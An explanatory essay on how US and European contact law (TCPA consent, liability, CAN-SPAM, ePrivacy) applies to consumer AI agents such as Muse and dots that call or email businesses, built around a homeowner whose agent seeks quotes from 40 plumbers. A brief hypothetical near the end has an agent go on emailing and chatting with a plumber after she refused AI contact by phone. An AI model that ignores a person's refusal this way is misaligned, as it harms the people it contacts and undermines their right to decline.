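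Meta's agent, Muse, started calling US businesses on behalf of paying subscribers in the same month, according to *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026). *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that another agent, Grok Bot, can call individuals who have consented.

OpenAI promotes its personal agents, called dots, mainly for online work. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a recently bought television and starts a refund request once the user approves. The voice calls that OpenAI describes in its Japanese launch post, *dots のご紹介* (2026), are between users and their own dots. A user who wants a dot to call someone else can use an add-on. *Hai AI phone call assistant* (Foroudian, 2026) lists dots among the assistants that can use Hai, a calling service still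 in testing.

Sometimes the agent also proposes the contact. In an OpenAI account quoted by Reynar (2026) in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, one tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. Muse also asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase, though it does some "low-risk" tasks without asking, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*. For now, a human usually approves the contact shortly before it happens, but people who tire of approving requests may give their agents more freedom.

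### Forty plumbers

Suppose a homeowner needs a new boiler and tells her AI agent to get quotes from 40 plumbers. It finds 25 office landlines and 15 mobile numbers in online listings. Some plumbers use the same mobile for work and family. The agent speaks first in a synthetic voice, so as the FCC reads the law, every call uses an artificial voice.

Section 227(b) applies to "any person" who makes such a call, including consumers, and it protects mobiles whatever their owners use them for. The agent therefore needs prior express consent to call the 15 mobiles, but not the 25 offices, because the landline clause protects only homes. The do-not-call rules don't apply to any of the 40 calls, because they restrict sales calls and the homeowner wants to buy.

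A customer with work to offer needs consent to ring the 15 mobiles because her assistant is a machine. Oddly, a human salesperson could ring the same numbers to sell van insurance without consent, provided that they were not on the do-not-call registry.

The plumbers may have given that consent by advertising their numbers. In 1992 the FCC reasoned that people who knowingly release a phone number have in effect invited calls to it, unless they say otherwise. A plumber who prints her mobile number beside "call for a free quote" has fairly clearly asked for this kind of call. Consent depends on context, so the same advertisement would not cover a call from an insurer's AI agent trying to sell her a policy. Even if the call is about a quote, she could argue that she expected to hear from customers, not from software that was also calling 39 of her competitors. If the listing is out of date and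 the number now belongs to someone else, there is no consent.

In *Chennette v. Porch.com* (2022), home-improvement contractors sued over automated texts that offered them customers. The Ninth Circuit let their claims proceed even though they used their mobiles for both work and personal calls. A homeowner who needs a boiler repaired is a more sympathetic defendant than a company selling leads, but the decision makes it hard to argue that a mobile loses its protection because its owner also uses it for business.

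Without consent, the 15 calls would cost the caller at least $7,500 in damages, or up to $22,500 if it knew it lacked consent. Few plumbers would sue a potential customer, and a lawyer would rather sue the company behind the agent. If 100,000 of the company's users made the same request, its software would place 1.5 million calls to mobile phones, and the minimum damages would be $750 million.

Each call must also begin by stating who is responsible for it, so the agent may have to choose between giving 40 strangers the homeowner's name and giving them the company's. Google warns users that it may give their names to the businesses it calls. In Britain and the EU, the marketing rules would not cover a request for quotes, but Article 50 of the AI Act would require that people in the EU be told the caller is an AI.

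### Who makes the call

Software is not a person, so someone else must have "made" an AI agent's calls. In its 2015 order, the FCC asked who took the steps necessary to physically place the call, and whether anyone else was so involved that they should count as having placed it. It considers all the circumstances, including whether a calling platform knowingly let its customers break the law.

The order applied this test to two apps that texted invitations to their users' contacts. TextMe's users tapped a button, chose whom to invite and tapped again to send, so the FCC held that the users had made the calls. Glide texted everyone in a user's contact list automatically, with little obvious control by the user, so the FCC held that Glide had made them. Applied to the homeowner, the test would probably give these results:

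| Arrangement | Who picks the plumbers | Who probably makes the call |
|---|---|---|
| She approves a plan for each call before the service dials | She does, or she accepts the agent's choice | She does, perhaps jointly with the service |
| She submits one form, as with Google's pricing calls | The company | The company |
| She sets a general goal, and the agent later decides to ring someone | The agent | Unsettled, but the company that runs the agent is the likelier answer |
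| She runs an open-source agent on her own computer and phone account | Her software | She does |

CALL-E, a calling add-on from the Singapore company AI Rudder, dials only after the user approves the exact plan for that call, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026). This approval step protects the user from calls she didn't want, but it also moves legal risk from the company to her by making her more like a TextMe user.

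She can do little with that responsibility because she doesn't know which numbers are mobiles or which plumbers have already refused AI calls, whereas the company could check both before dialling. A better test would be who chose the recipients and who could have checked them. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the main US law on commercial email, exempts a company that only passes on a message automatically, provided someone else identified the recipients. A similar rule for calls would protect a platform such as Twilio when it only connects them, but not a company whose agent had drawn up the list of plumbers.

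Under agency law, a person can be liable for a call that someone else made. In 2013 the FCC held that a seller can be responsible for a telemarketer's calls if it authorised them, led others to believe that it had, or knowingly accepted the benefits. Applied literally, this rule puts the homeowner in the seller's position and the AI company in the telemarketer's. But agency also depends on control, and she has no control over how Google's software dials, so a court would probably hesitate to hold her liable for its mistakes.

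Since *McLaughlin*, trial judges need not adopt the FCC's test for what it means to "make" a call. A judge who decides it means physically dialling might hold the calling platform responsible, but not the company whose agent chose the number.

### How email and business texting compare

Other kinds of automated contact already have their own rules. American phone companies require businesses that send texts from software to register themselves and their campaigns, usually through a private body called The Campaign Registry.

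| | Machine-voiced call to a mobile | Commercial email | Text sent by a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is consent needed first? | Yes | No, the sender may write until the person objects | Yes, under the phone companies' own rules |
| How people refuse | In any reasonable way, but since 25 November 2026 a caller may announce an FCC-approved method as the only one | A working opt-out in every email | Usually by replying "stop" |
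| Who can block the sender | Phone companies | Mailbox companies such as Google | The registry and phone companies |
| Can the recipient sue? | Yes, for at least $500 a call | Not under CAN-SPAM | Sometimes, under the autodialer or do-not-call rules |

### Consent and refusal

Requiring consent before contact suits the phone because a ringing phone interrupts people immediately. An email can wait, so it is reasonable to regulate email less strictly. The American CAN-SPAM Act does so, but Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent for marketing emails to individuals too. Both laws, however, deal with marketing. The homeowner's request promotes nothing, so her agent could email all 40 plumbers without breaching CAN-SPAM.

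Different rules apply when the user is selling. OpenAI suggests that a dot can help set up a side business and then "keep looking for leads". If the dot then emailed those leads a sales pitch, each message would need an honest subject line, a postal address and a way to opt out, and the business would have to honor opt-out requests within ten business days.

A national opt-out list works for phone calls partly because phone numbers are easy to guess, so a dishonest caller gains little from the list. Congress asked the FTC to consider a similar list for email. In 2004 the FTC advised against it, mainly because nobody could reliably tell who had sent an email, so spammers could have used the list as a directory of working addresses. A list of chat accounts would carry the same risk.

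Businesses that don't want calls from AI agents must opt out of each company's agent separately, as voters must with political groups. A dealership that opts out of Gemini's calls can still get calls from Muse. One shared list of business numbers would solve this for phone calls, and the do-not-call registry shows that a government can run one.

Contact between two AI agents may not need a consent rule. AI callers already sometimes reach other AIs, and OpenAI has an AI agent answer its English-language support line. If a plumber's agent answers a call, the call doesn't interrupt anyone. Unlike a phone number, the agent could also publish terms for other agents to read before they make contact, such as that it accepts requests for boiler quotes but not sales pitches. The plumber would still need some protection, because thousands of agents asking for free quotes could take up more of her time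 than the resulting work was worth.

### Identity and gatekeepers

When someone complains about a phone call, investigators can trace it to the originating provider, and other phone companies can refuse that provider's traffic. Email has a looser version of this. A domain, such as a company's web address, can sign its messages, which shows where an email came from but not who wrote it. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints low. A sender who fails reaches fewer inboxes. This is faster than cutting off a phone company, which requires FCC notices and orders, but a sender whom Google blocks by mistake has no regulator to appeal to.

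Registration for business texts is more demanding. A company must give its legal name and tax number, describe its campaign, supply sample messages and explain how the recipients agreed to receive them. The FCC's proposed know-your-customer rules for calls would not require this last explanation. Phone companies designed the registration scheme for businesses with campaigns, so it fits the homeowner badly. If her agent texts 40 plumbers through a cloud service, it may have to register first. If it uses her own phone, its messages look like any other person's.

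Websites can also block agents themselves. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Many businesses hang up on AI callers, according to a TechCrunch report that Owen (2026) discusses in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you*. These refusals take little effort and need no new law, but they block agents that people use responsibly as well as those they abuse.

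The telephone model also assumes that a company can cut off a user who misuses its service. That holds for Gemini, Muse and dots, because Google, Meta and OpenAI run them and could suspend such a user. It is much less true of open-source agents that people run on their own computers. Those people's email and phone providers could still act, but each would see only part of what the agent was doing.

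### Scarce numbers and damages for each contact

Phone numbers are limited and a provider has to assign each one, but this slows robocallers only a little because they can get numbers in bulk through resellers. Email addresses cost almost nothing, and one person can run many copies of an agent. Subscription fees, such as Muse's $20 a month, make outreach somewhat more expensive, but Gemini's task mode is free.

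To deter bulk email, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in 1992 that every message carry the answer to a small computing puzzle, which would take little work for one message but a lot for a million. The puzzle would barely deter a sender who already pays for a language model to write each message. A deposit that the sender loses if the recipient objects might work better because it would charge only for unwanted contact, but every email provider would have to agree on how to collect it.

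The TCPA's damages of $500 a call deter honest companies because recipients can sue without proving a loss. Recipients of email have no such right under CAN-SPAM. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each unlawful email, but it has to find the sender and choose to bring a case.

Copying the phone rule, by contrast, would make the penalties too high. If the homeowner's agent sent ten messages to each of the 40 plumbers while negotiating a price, a penalty of $500 a message would come to $200,000. A penalty for each person contacted unlawfully, or for each refusal the sender ignored, would be more sensible.

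### Giving agents an identity

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, suggests giving each running copy of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that people who deal with it can use to look up information about it. The plumber could then find out who operates the agent, whether it has any safety certification and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues consider identifiers most justified where AI could have large effects, such as when it contacts real humans.

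*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) discusses real-time monitoring and activity logs, which would let an investigator reconstruct what an agent had done. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares such tools to the shared protocols that make the internet work. It discusses tying an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company and giving agents separate channels. A plumber, for example, could then send all agents' requests to one inbox and keep her phone for people.

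*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South, Marro and colleagues, builds on existing website log-in standards to let a user give an agent a digital credential that records whom it acts for and what it may do. The homeowner's agent could prove that it had authority to request quotes but not to sign a contract. The signature on a signed phone call authenticates only the calling number.

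Gemini makes purchases through a system called the Agent Payments Protocol, and users can set a hard spending cap, Newsroom America reports. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, agents sign their requests to websites so the site can check which operator sent them. Neither helps someone who gets a phone call from an agent. The agent could read out an identifier, but the person could not easily check it during the call. The data packet that phone companies sign could in principle carry a mark for AI callers, if customers truthfully told the companies which calls to mark.

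### Privacy, open access and cost

If an AI agent's identifier can be traced to its user by name, it creates a record of whom the user contacted. This may not matter when the agent is collecting boiler quotes, but it could when the agent is looking for a divorce lawyer or an abortion clinic. One remedy is for the identifier to name only the company that runs the agent, and to let investigators obtain the user's name through a court.

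*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, describes another approach, in which people prove to an online service that they are real without revealing who they are. Because each issuer gives a person only one credential, a service could also limit how much contact one person's agents make. That would make contact somewhat scarcer than it is by email. But people could lend or sell their credentials, and those without identity documents might struggle to get one.

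Open access is harder to protect. If Google, Resy and the phone companies accepted only agents with approved identifiers, they could in effect decide who may build an agent. A student's open-source project might never get approval, while Gemini and Muse would get it easily. It would help to publish the conditions for approval and allow appeals, but this would require someone to handle the appeals.

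Refusing all agents could also exclude people who find phone calls difficult. Tom Loosemore asks in *AI Agents Hit The Phones* (2026) whether letting Muse ring a service for a customer might count as a "reasonable adjustment", a change that British equality law can require for disabled people. He also fears that some people will misuse the argument. A deaf man whose agent rings the plumber has much the same claim to an exemption as someone who speaks through an assistive device, but the FCC's proposed exemption for such devices may not cover an agent that holds the conversation without him.

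Developers would also have to pay to issue identifiers, and recipients would have to pay for software to read them. As with in-call disclosure, the plumber would gain little if only honest agents carried one. Identifiers are more useful on websites and between agents, where software can check every visitor and turn away those it cannot identify.

### The phone rules or one rule for every channel

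Supporters of the telephone model can point out that it already exists and that much of it does not depend on the technology. Callers must give their names and stop when asked, someone is responsible for the calls, and the person called can sue. The threat of $750 million in damages would make a large company check its phone numbers carefully before letting an agent call them. A company whose agent sends unwanted emails faces no comparable threat.

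Opponents can answer that the heaviest restrictions depend on a synthetic voice. Calling 15 mobiles with the homeowner's request could cost $7,500, but an agent could email the same request to 15,000 plumbers without triggering the TCPA. An agent can also switch from calls to emails in seconds, so strict phone rules may move outreach to other channels without reducing it. The rules also rest on the assumption that automated contact is a nuisance, but a plumber who is short of work may welcome it.

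A rule covering every channel would apply to whoever ran the agent. Suppose a plumber tells a homeowner's AI agent on the phone that she doesn't want any more requests from AI. The next morning the agent emails her, and in the afternoon it uses the chat box on her website. Her refusal ended any consent to more machine-voiced calls, but CAN-SPAM does not forbid the email and no telephone rule covers the chat. Under a rule covering every channel, her refusal on the phone would also prohibit the email and the chat.

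Under European data protection law, a person can already object to a company's use of her details for direct marketing, and the company must then stop using them for marketing by phone, email or post. Britain's data regulator, the ICO, has also begun to address AI agents directly. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* reports that the ICO announced the agreement, which covers dots in the UK, on 2 December, after a similar statement about Muse in November. However, a voluntary scheme doesn't give the plumber a right to refuse contact.

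A general rule would need to define "agent", and the FCC's attempt to define an AI-generated call shows how easily a definition can cover too much. The definition should include an email that software decides to send, but not one that a person dictates and software tidies up. An outsider would find it hard to tell these apart, and many messages will fall between them. Requiring agents to disclose that they are AI in every email and chat would also raise First Amendment objections in the United States.

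Some channels also intrude more than others. An email at three in the morning is harmless, unlike a phone call. Rules on consent, calling hours and damages reflect how much a contact disturbs people, so they should depend on the channel. The duties to say who is responsible and to respect a refusal mean the same thing on every channel, so a general rule suits them better. Even under a general rule, the plumber's refusal would bind only the company whose agent heard it, and another company's agent could call her an hour later.
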